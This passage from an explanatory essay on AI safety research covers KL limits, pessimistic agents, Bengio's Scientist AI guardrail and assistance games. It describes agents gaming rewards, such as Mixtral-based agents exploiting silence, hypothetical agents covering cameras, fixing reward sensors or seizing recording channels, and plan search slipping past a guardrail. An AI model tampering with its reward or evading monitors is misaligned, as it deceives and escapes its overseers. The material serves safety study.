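They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. An RL agent and Mixtral continued a conversation between a teacher and a student, with the agent choosing the teacher's words and Mixtral writing the student's. After each of the student's replies, a small program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

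Mixtral was also the base policy. The researchers set a fixed limit on the agent's total divergence from it over the whole conversation, and built the agent's network so that it could not exceed this limit. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

The agents learned to say nothing. If the teacher's line was empty, the student's next line tended to be empty too, and an empty line counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty lines used so few tokens that the agent could collect this reward many times. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent could make the teacher fall silent and also switch from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it could not reliably keep the student silent, but it used almost all 10 nats trying. In both cases, most of the divergence from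 Mixtral came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty lines, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of transcripts. It rated the untrained base model's teacher above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of pairs and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%. The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations without increasing the budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty lines stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A small average divergence per token therefore gives little assurance about how an agent will behave in a long conversation.

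A budget of 10 nats means, roughly, that the base model would produce a conversation like the agent's once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so they infer that the agent's behavior was further from people's than from Mixtral's. They have no count of real conversations to confirm this. If Mixtral's training text included many broken transcripts with missing lines, silence might be less unusual in that data than it seems.

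The experiment shows that an agent can use a small budget to push a language model into simple, unhelpful behavior that the model then continues by itself, but it doesn't show an agent tampering with its reward. Silence was a simple behavior that happened to earn reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their claim that reward-maximizing policies are simple because they maximize reward.

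Over a long working life, an agent needs a far larger divergence budget for useful work than for switching to a simple bad policy, so a budget that allows the work also allows the switch. To finish the fifty-step task every time, an agent has to diverge from the imitator by at least log 70,000, or about 11 nats, which is already more than the smaller budget in the experiment. Each further task of the same kind requires another 11 nats, whereas the switch uses up budget only once. A budget that the agent cannot carry over from one task to the next would be safer, provided that seizing the reward process requires much more than 11 nats. Nobody has measured how much divergence that would require with a real language model as the base policy.

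Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. They accept that any limit strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior could hold back a superhuman agent, and they aim for performance that is only moderately superhuman.

### Training without the penalty

Some published training methods have dropped the KL penalty. The best known is *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using a modified version of GRPO, a common RL algorithm that normally includes the penalty.

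The DAPO researchers' reason for removing the penalty was that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. They did not report that it had held back learning. Their model scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for their first attempt with ordinary GRPO. They attribute the gain to other changes:

| Change, added in this order | Score afterwards |
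|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| Ignoring answers cut off for length | 36% |
| Letting unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Penalizing overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Giving every token equal weight | 42% |
| Skipping problems that the model always or never solves | 50% |

No row isolates the effect of removing the KL penalty, so the 20-point gain doesn't show how much the penalty reduces performance. The third row is weak evidence that tight limits can slow learning. DAPO keeps a limit on how much each update changes the model, and loosening it for unlikely tokens raised the score by two points. But that limit is relative to the model's most recent version, so it restricts how fast the model changes, not how far it moves in total. The loosened setting lets a token's probability rise by 28% per update, so nineteen updates could in principle take a token from 1% to near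 certainty.

A penalty severely limited learning in one small experiment with a flawed reward. Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant penalty per token, but once their agent found a strategy with a high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything useful, so they switched to a fixed budget.

Other researchers have adopted DAPO's change. *UloRL* (2025) leaves out the penalty when training models to produce very long answers, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its standard algorithm, with no KL term in the objective. Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2026), by contrast, kept the penalty in all their main experiments. They observe that RL without one usually stays fairly close to the base policy, because training starts there and rarely continues until the model stops improving. Longer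 training runs would weaken this tendency.

Published methods may also be a poor guide to commercial ones. The DAPO researchers complained that the makers of leading reasoning models conceal key details of their training.

Keeping the KL penalty can improve performance in some respects. In the formula for the best policy, two answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the base policy, so dropping one correct method for another gains nothing. Nicolicioiu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which two separate groups of 25 actions, out of 100, earn reward. GRPO with any KL penalty above zero learned to use both groups. Retaining several methods should help with problems that a model solves only after many attempts, where Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did worse than their base models.

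The effect of limiting divergence from the base policy also depends on the quality of the reward. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained models on an imperfect stand-in for a "real" reward. As the models moved away from the base policy, the real reward first rose and then fell, so a limit on divergence can prevent that fall. DAPO had less need of a limit because it rewarded only correct final answers, which a program could check exactly. But when an agent writes software for a test suite it can exploit, dropping the penalty for divergence removes one of the few things that keep it close to ordinary programming.

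## Pessimistic agents and the Scientist AI proposal

A pessimistic agent rates each plan by the worst result that any credible theory of the world predicts. It may depart from familiar behavior, whereas quantilizers and KL penalties keep an agent close to it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines such an agent and proves theorems about its safety and performance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has since proposed the Scientist AI, a system that would make predictions without pursuing goals and could use similar caution to block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

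### The worst credible case

The pessimistic agent starts with a large collection of world-models, each a complete theory of how actions lead to observations and rewards. It gives every model a weight and updates the weights as evidence arrives, so models that predict well gain weight. The developer chooses a number β between 0 and 1. The agent takes models from heaviest to lightest until their combined weight exceeds β. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, then chooses the plan whose lowest figure is highest.

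Suppose the agent with the box and the camera has three world-models, which predict these average rewards:

| World-model | Weight | Honest work | Covering the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is what the camera records | 70% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Reward is the number on the box | 25% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Reward stops forever once the lens is covered | 5% | 0.7 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes average expected reward covers the camera, because that yields 0.75 on average and honest work yields 0.7. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.9 considers the first two models, whose combined weight is 95%. The worst-case expected reward for covering the camera is 0.2, so the agent works honestly. With β = 0.6, it would consider only the first model and cover the camera.

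The cautious agent doesn't run a quick test. Covering the lens for one step would lose a little reward if the second model were right, so the worst case for testing is slightly below 0.7. An ordinary agent would accept that small loss for what it might learn. Cohen and Hutter describe this protection against tampering as informal and unsettled. The protection depends on the second model keeping enough weight for the agent to consider it.

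An agent that avoids experiments needs another way to learn, so it has a human mentor who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor takes over for that step. The mentor also takes over whenever every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

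### Events without precedent

The main safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened, such as a leak of a particular gas. The argument adds one rule to the true model of the world: if E ever happens, all later rewards are zero. No evidence can count against this amended model until E happens, as with the amended programs that let an agent escape a KL limit. Here the amendment makes the agent safer, because a pessimistic agent avoids bad outcomes it cannot rule out. If β is high enough, the agent always considers the amended model, so the worst case for any plan that immediately causes E is zero. The agent then chooses another plan or calls its mentor.

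If w is the starting weight of the true model and c is the amended model's starting weight as a fraction of w, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw).

The developer doesn't have to describe E or be able to recognize it, but the theorem requires that E be simple enough for the agent's models to compute and that the true model be in the agent's collection.

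The theorem's guarantee can require extreme caution. Suppose each extra bit in a model's description halves its starting weight, E takes 20 bits to describe, and the true model starts with a weight of 10%. To be 99% sure that the agent won't cause E, the developer must set β within about one billionth of 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the true model's weight and make the requirement less severe.

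The guarantee covers only the action that brings E about, and the agent may still lead its mentor toward causing E. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, heads earns 1, and tails earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Let E be the moment when an observer becomes 99% certain that the choices are biased. The mentor alone would probably never cause E, but with the agent playing, E is certain to happen. By the safety theorem, the mentor very probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. The mentor must therefore avoid causing a disaster both when working alone and from situations that the agent has created.

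### What caution costs

The performance theorem is much like the one for BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room. Any shortfall against the mentor shrinks toward zero over time, and so does the probability of calling the mentor. But Cohen and Hutter don't prove how quickly this happens. An agent that called its mentor at step t with probability 1/ln t would satisfy the theorem and still make about 79,000 calls in its first million steps. They explain that tighter limits on lost reward are impossible in fully general environments, because an agent can fall into a trap it never recovers from.

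Pessimism makes it harder for the agent to do anything new. The safety theorem doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones, so an agent cautious enough to avoid causing the first leak of a gas will also avoid being the first to use a new drug, if that event is equally easy to describe. The mentor has to use the drug first. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take approaches 0, provided the agent's models can compute which actions those are. The agent can still outperform the mentor by choosing the mentor's better actions more often, as it does with the coin, but it could not make a move like AlphaGo's 37th if no human mentor would ever play it.

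No theorem guarantees that the agent will beat its mentor in general. Cohen and Hutter expect it to, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. A 99% pessimist could exploit such patterns, but the gas-leak example requires confidence of about a billion to one. An agent can meet that stricter standard when evidence accumulates. If a pattern starts at even odds and each observation favors it two to one, seven observations are enough for 99% certainty and thirty for a billion to one. But no number of observations can rule out a model in which the pattern fails the first time anyone tries something new. Pessimism therefore probably reduces capability only a little in familiar work and much more in research and invention.

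Like BoMAI, the agent considers far too many models to run on any realistic problem, so developers would need a workable approximation. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, who found that assuming the worst possible outcome of every action, the most extreme form of pessimism, did more harm than good.

A moderate form of pessimism can improve performance in offline RL, where an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The agent can't test its plans, so an ordinary planner tends to choose ones that look good only because its world-model is wrong. In 2022, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes introduced RAMBO, which trains a world-model to predict poor results for the agent's plans while still matching the recorded data. The agent then learns to do well in this unfavorable model. They reported that RAMBO did better overall than earlier methods on standard simulated robot-control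 tasks. Several of those methods were also pessimistic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of pessimism, but it does show that caution can improve performance when the alternative is to trust a faulty model. RAMBO has no mentor and no guarantee about unprecedented events, so its results don't measure how much those features would reduce performance.

### An imitator that asks for help

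Pessimism can also correct an imitator's tendency to give some probability to actions that people would never take. This tendency lets an RL agent get around a KL limit. The imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda considers several credible models of its demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator for help.

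For example, suppose three credible models assign probabilities of 60%, 50% and 55% to turning left, and 40%, 50% and 40% to turning right. The third model also assigns a 5% probability to driving off the road. The cautious imitator turns left 50% of the time, turns right 40% of the time, never drives off the road, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. An ordinary imitator that averaged the three models equally would drive off the road 1.7% of the time. An RL agent with that average as its base policy could drive off the road more often with only a limited KL divergence from the base policy. With the cautious imitator as the base policy, any chance of driving off the road makes the divergence infinite.

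The extra safety requires more of the demonstrator's time, mostly in unfamiliar situations, where the credible models disagree. Cohen and colleagues show that using this imitator as the base policy would in theory avoid the failure they found in KL regularization. But nobody can run the imitator in its exact form, and Cohen and colleagues say they lack the tools to test the proposal.

### A predictor without a goal

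Bengio and his colleagues set out the Scientist AI design in 2025, and he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, that year to develop it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The core of the system is a predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Ideally, this would be the probability obtained by Bayesian reasoning from a prior belief and all the training data. A neural network would approximate it, sometimes by proposing explanations, estimating how likely each is, and averaging over them.

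A language model learns to continue text as its author would, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Bengio and colleagues would convert most text into records of who said what. "The drug is safe" would become "the manufacturer wrote in 2024 that the drug is safe." The predictor would then have to explain why the manufacturer wrote this, and consider, among other explanations, that the drug is safe. It would also treat a writer's wish to stay alive as a fact about the writer.

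The second safeguard, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, is that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. Their example shows why accuracy alone is not enough. Suppose a number rises or falls by one each day, and publishing any forecast between 25% and 75% for the chance of a rise makes that the actual chance. A predictor with a hidden goal of bringing the number to 10 could forecast 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. All its forecasts would be accurate, and they would steer the number to 10.

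Consequence invariance requires the predictor to treat futures alike if they differ only in ways that the prior belief cannot distinguish. In the example, rising from 5 is the mirror image of falling from −5, so the forecasts of a rise at 5 and at −5 must add up to 100%. The steering predictor forecasts 75% at both, so it breaks the rule. However, a predictor that steers the number toward 0 satisfies the rule, a gap that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They require the training process to be invariant, rather than every predictor it produces, and say this invariance is difficult to check from a system's outputs.

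These rules limit the predictor's capability, though Bengio and colleagues argue that it should be about as knowledgeable as a language model trained with the same data and computation, because it would need to retain the information that a language model uses to predict text. The rules allow developers to add records of what happened after earlier predictions to the data for a later training run, but not to use those outcomes to reward a predictor or to choose between predictors. RL relies on such rewards to teach an agent to recover from errors and search for information over many steps.

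### The guardrail

LawZero intends to use the predictor first as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail converts each probability p to log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α. If an answer would raise the risk from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by 2.3, so a guardrail with α = 1 would withhold it. For an agent, the guardrail would apply the same test to proposed actions and replace rejected ones with a conservative default.

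Small risks can add up even if no single action reaches the threshold. If an agent takes 100 actions that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1, and the increases add, the odds of harm become about 22,000 times as high. Bengio and colleagues note that a real deployment would also have to limit the total risk.

This guardrail averages over hypotheses to get a single probability for each case, so it can let through an action that is very dangerous under one credible hypothesis. Suppose three hypotheses have weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the action's chance of causing harm under each is 0.1%, 1% and 50%, respectively. The weighted average is about 2.8%, which would pass a 5% limit. A guardrail that used the worst case would block the action.

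In 2024, Bengio, Cohen and other researchers studied worst-case guardrails of this kind, in which an ideal Bayesian predictor, or oracle, estimates the risks. The basic guarantee comes from an inequality that Cohen and Hutter also use. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the probability that its weight ever falls to δw or below is at most δ. Suppose the guardrail checks every hypothesis with a weight above δw and blocks an action if any of them predicts a risk above the limit. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action it allows is within the limit for as long as the system runs.

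With w = 1/1,000 and δ = 1%, the guardrail has to check every hypothesis whose weight is above one in 100,000. There can be nearly 100,000 of these, and finding them means searching a far larger set of possible hypotheses. Nobody knows w for the real world, and a smaller value would mean checking more hypotheses.

Each additional hypothesis can also raise a false alarm. If each of 1,000 wrong hypotheses wrongly predicts harm from its own random 0.5% of harmless actions, the guardrail blocks over 99% of harmless actions. Hypotheses that fit the same data would make the same predictions much more often than this, so the real figure should be lower. More data will also eliminate many wrong hypotheses. But, as with the pessimistic agent, data can't eliminate a hypothesis that predicts disaster only in situations that have never occurred, so false alarms will be most common when an agent attempts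 something new.

Averaging avoids the search for the worst hypothesis, but it still takes a lot of compute. The guardrail needs two risk estimates per action, so averaging each one over 20 proposed explanations would take at least 40 evaluations. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. A company with a leading agent might therefore have to train a second model on a similar scale, then run it at every step.

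### Could training produce a dishonest predictor?

A guardrail is useless if its predictor systematically hides danger. The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the chance that training produces a predictor that would cause serious harm even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Possible predictors are grouped by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, under the random distribution from which training starts. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

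Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. If an attack needed 20 wrong approvals and each had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 20 would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But mistakes in a neural network are rarely independent. A network that wrongly treats one family of chemicals as harmless could make all 20 mistakes for the same reason.

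They argue that C is small because training gives no reward for causing harm, so it would increase the share of dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C rather than proving one. As a test, they suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

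### Turning a predictor back into an agent

A developer could turn an honest predictor into an agent with a short program that generates a thousand plans, uses the predictor to estimate the reward from each, and carries out the plan with the highest estimate. If covering the camera would bring the most reward, an honest predictor will give that plan the highest estimate, and the program will carry it out. The predictor's honesty and consequence invariance don't prevent this, because the program, rather than the predictor, selects plans for their consequences.

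Bengio and colleagues respond by putting any goal-seeking in separate code that people can inspect, with the predictor as its guardrail. The goal would be written in that code, not hidden in a network as an ordinary RL agent's goals are, and the predictor could report whether a plan involves tampering. This is an advantage, but their safety argument doesn't extend to the complete agent.

Searching many plans also gives harmful ones more chances to pass the guardrail. Suppose 200 of the thousand plans are harmful and the guardrail catches 99% of them. Two harmful plans get through, along with the harmless ones. If tampering brings more reward than honest work, the program will choose one of those two. A 99% detection rate therefore gives little protection when the agent prefers the plans that the guardrail misses. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in specifying harm, and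 write that a definition able to withstand this kind of search would arguably already solve the alignment problem.

Limiting the number of plans, or letting people choose among them, would reduce the pressure but also some of the benefit of automation. LawZero says the design involves "no trade-off between accuracy and safety." Even if that is true of the predictor, an agent needs more than accurate forecasts to finish a software project, and it will complete less of the project if a guardrail blocks useful steps.

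### What LawZero has built

LawZero has published a theory and a plan, but no measurements of a working Scientist AI. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that converts text into records of who said what, but gives no finished algorithm for it. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced an NVIDIA donation of computing resources that it said would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. Canada and Germany have also committed 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, and LawZero plans to use part of it for computing infrastructure.

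The experiment on LawZero's *Research* page in late November 2026 studied existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these types of disturbance in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to recognize that it is being trained. The experiment is relevant to detecting deception, but it doesn't test the Scientist AI.

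The page lists no test of the guardrail. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. LawZero could test it on recorded agent runs in which reviewers had already marked the harmful actions, and measure how many of those it caught, how many harmless actions it blocked, and how much computation it used. Recordings don't show how much work an agent would fail to finish because harmless actions were blocked, so LawZero would also need to compare agents on live tasks with and without the guardrail.

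## Agents that treat reward as evidence about a goal

Guardrails, short horizons and limits on divergence restrain an agent that would still gain from forging its reward. A different approach is to give the agent the goal of bringing about whatever a person wants to happen in the world. The agent doesn't know exactly what that is, so it treats rewards, or the person's behavior, as evidence. Forging a reward wouldn't help it achieve this goal, just as adjusting the bathroom scale doesn't help someone lose weight.

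Suppose an assistant has to sort its owner's photographs. It gives a 60% probability to her wanting them sorted by date and 40% to her wanting them sorted by person. It sorts one page by person and waits to see if she presses the reward key, which she would do 90% of the time if she wanted that order and 10% of the time if she didn't. If she presses it, Bayes' rule gives

P(by person | she presses) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 86%.

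If she doesn't press it, the probability that she wants them sorted by date rises to 93%. The assistant sorts the album correctly 90% of the time if it follows this evidence, compared with 60% if it relies on its first guess.

Now suppose the assistant presses the key itself. It knows that the key would go down whatever she wanted, so

P(by person | it presses) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = 40%.

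The agent's belief hasn't changed, so it would still sort the album correctly only 60% of the time. Keeping its owner away from the key would also hurt the agent, because her presses give it useful evidence about its goal. In principle, such an agent can plan far ahead and find better methods than any person would. But the argument holds only if the agent knows where its evidence came from and considers only goals that concern the photographs.

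### Learning a goal from reward

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) showed that an agent can treat reward as evidence and still tamper with it. The paper's agent starts by assigning a probability to each of a range of possible utility functions, which are rules that give every state of the world a score. When it receives a reward r in state s, it keeps only the utility functions that give s a score of r, so its expected utility always equals its expected reward. It therefore tampers whenever an ordinary RL agent would.

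For example, a chess program might assign a probability of two-thirds to losing being worth −1 and one-third to losing being worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. It could lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at +1. Because it would then treat the reading as proof that losing is worth +1, it values this plan at +1 and the neutral position at 0. The photo assistant avoided this mistake by accounting for having pressed the key itself. A designer can't easily ensure that a neural network does this, because it is hard to find where the network represents the condition of its own sensors.

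Everitt and Hutter instead compare two of the agent's predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will show reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability that the true goal gives s a score of r, according to the agent's current beliefs. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action could lead to,

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r.

With the sensor fixed at +1, the chess program assigns probability 1 to the sensor showing +1 after a loss, but only 1/3 to a loss being worth +1. The rule therefore forbids the plan. The rule does allow the program to lose with a working sensor, but the program's expected value for that is (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 1 = −1/3, so it ranks the neutral position higher.

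Under this rule, they prove, the value of an action a reduces to

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × C(u) × u(s),

where the sum runs over states s and utility functions u, and C(u) is the agent's present belief in u. Reward has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. It can still learn from the rewards it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge: deciding to look tells you nothing about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk does.

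They also ran a simulation with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward signal. The RL agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at its maximum. The constrained agent worked out which actions the rule allowed, and under most settings these led only to states with an undistorted signal.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The designer also has to supply initial beliefs about the goal that match the agent's predictions of honest rewards. A trained network's two predictions would rarely match exactly. A rule that required an exact match would forbid nearly everything, including useful work, while a looser rule might allow some tampering. Everitt and Hutter leave open how closely the predictions need to match, so it is unknown how much capability an agent would lose under the rule on a realistic task.

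### When the evidence is wrong

A sensor can also mislead an agent that isn't trying to tamper with it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical household robot that discovers it can get the highest possible reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. A robot trying to learn its true goal should ignore this reading, but only if it has reason to think the reading is false.

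Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that without further assumptions, no agent can learn which readings to trust. Every possible world has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the sensor makes whatever errors are needed to give the same readings. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns a true reward of 0.9 per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. An agent's regret is the true reward it misses compared with the best agent that knows which world it is in. Under the theorem, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret any agent could have.

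Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by assuming that only a few places have faulty readings, that the agent can get from any place to any other, and that high rewards are common. They could still construct worlds where an agent that uses reward only as evidence does as badly as an ordinary RL agent. With 100 places where readings might be faulty, both can miss 99% of the maximum reward. These worlds are worst cases, so an agent might do much better in a typical one. But they expose a weakness of ordinary reward. The robot learns what the shower is worth only while standing in it, so no other reading can contradict the false one.

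An agent can overcome this problem if it can learn about a place from somewhere else. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower, or learn from stories what people think of such behavior. Suppose at most q places distort the evidence. The agent can learn the true reward of every place if it can observe each one either from a place known to be reliable or from more than 2q places. With three faulty places, observing from seven is enough, because at least four of them give the correct reward. Under these conditions, the average regret per step of an agent that uses reward as evidence falls to zero.

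This could take a long time. The proof uses an agent that explores at random. With 100 places, four possible actions and an average journey of up to ten steps between any two places, the proof guarantees success only within about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps. An agent that explored more sensibly would presumably need far fewer, but it would still need people to provide the extra evaluations and a designer who knows roughly how many places are faulty.

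### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

People's behavior can provide evidence even when they give no rewards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, which only the person knows at the start. Both want to maximize the expected value of

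Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(s, h, a; θ),

where s is the state at step t, h is the person's action, a is the assistant's action and θ is the hidden goal. The assistant gains by watching the person and asking questions when it is unsure. Deceiving the person doesn't help it, because its success depends on θ rather than on the person's opinion of its work.

An assistant can still misread what it sees. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an assistant always perceives the same human action in one state, whatever the person does there. Its perception could be faulty in that state, or the person could like the state. If the assistant considers a fault less likely, it concludes that the person likes the state, and it stays there permanently. Its observations in other states don't correct the mistake.

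Cohen objects that the incentive to tamper could return. Cohen and colleagues' argument about reward applies to any agent that learns about its goal from observations, and they list inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behavior, among the approaches that concern them. An assistant receives only a recording of what a person does, such as video or typed text. If it watches someone make breakfast every morning, it might conclude that the goal is for there to be breakfast, or for the camera to record human-like breakfast-making, since both explain everything it has seen. If it acts on the second goal, it can do best by taking over the camera and feeding it suitable recordings. Cohen told Hear This Idea that a chatbot might similarly treat its user's praise as its whole goal, then interfere with what the microphone picks up.

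The photo assistant had no such incentive because it considered only two goals, both about photographs. If it also assigned some probability to the goal of having the key pressed, it could have a reason to press the key itself.

One reply is that the assistant should start with strong beliefs about what people want. Hardly anyone makes breakfast for the sake of the recording, so an assistant that knows a lot about people could consider this explanation extremely unlikely, even if a detailed model of cameras and computers makes it easier to state. This is a better defense than an ordinary RL agent has, since that agent's reward is just a number and need not reflect anything a person would want. But the defense works only if the assistant is trying to satisfy the person. If training gives it the aim of making the recordings look right, knowing what people want won't deter it.

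Another reply is to give the assistant several kinds of evidence, as Everitt and colleagues recommend, so that it could compare the recordings with stories and people's careful judgments. Cohen could answer that these also reach the assistant through physical channels, and that it might take control of them all. The proof that richer feedback works assumes that most channels, or at least one known to the designer, stay reliable.

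### Goals that behavior does not reveal

An assistant also needs to know how people make mistakes. Suppose someone loses a chess game. She may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Both explanations predict the same moves, so watching more of her games doesn't help. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem in general, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one. The designer has to add assumptions about how people's actions relate to their goals.

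An assistant that makes wrong assumptions about why people choose things can be confidently unhelpful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and wants to be healthy. Common methods of learning a reward function from people's choices treat these cases alike because they assume that people choose what is immediately rewarding, although people also choose things that will lead to rewards later.

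Even a small error of this kind can ruin the result. Suppose a project has a halfway stage with a reward of −1 per step and a final stage with a reward of 100. After finishing, the agent waits an average of 100 steps before it can start again. Finishing the project every time earns about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function gives the halfway stage +5 instead of −1, because people are pleased to see progress. Under the learned function, finishing earns about 1.03 per step and staying at the halfway stage forever earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, where its true reward is −1 per step.

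Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard method makes an extreme form of this error when people compare single steps by how promising the resulting situations are: it learns a reward function that equals how promising each situation is, up to a constant. They also point to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Uncertainty about the goal wouldn't necessarily prevent this error, because an assistant with the wrong model of human choice becomes more certain of the wrong goal as it sees more choices.

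Some researchers try to build agents that help people without inferring their goals. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues describe a robot that wrongly infers which door a person wants to use. A robot that instead tries to increase the person's options opens two useful doors and ignores two others, one because it is too small and one because it leads to the same place as another door. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops a version meant to scale to larger problems, in which the agent maximizes the influence of the person's actions on their surroundings. Such an agent doesn't need a model of what the person wants, but without one it can't finish a specific job for them.

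### A building assistant in Minecraft

Planning is harder when the goal is unknown, because the assistant has to consider many possible goals and how the person would act under each. Earlier experiments with assistance games involved fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) designed a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, based on the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both of them 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them 1.

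An assistant trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, learned to do almost nothing. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, and the shared reward also depends on what the person does, so the training signal barely showed which of the assistant's actions had helped. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself. Sharing the reward removes that incentive but makes learning harder, which is a small example of a safety measure reducing capability.

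Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. The researchers tested the assistants with two simulated people, one that only imitated human players and one that also planned ahead.

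| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Imitator | Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| Imitator | AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |
| Imitator with planning | None | 90% | 245 | – |
| Imitator with planning | Trained to predict builders' actions | 90% | 240 | 2% |
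| Imitator with planning | Then trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90% | 241 | 3% |
| Imitator with planning | AssistanceZero | 93% | 179 | 26% |

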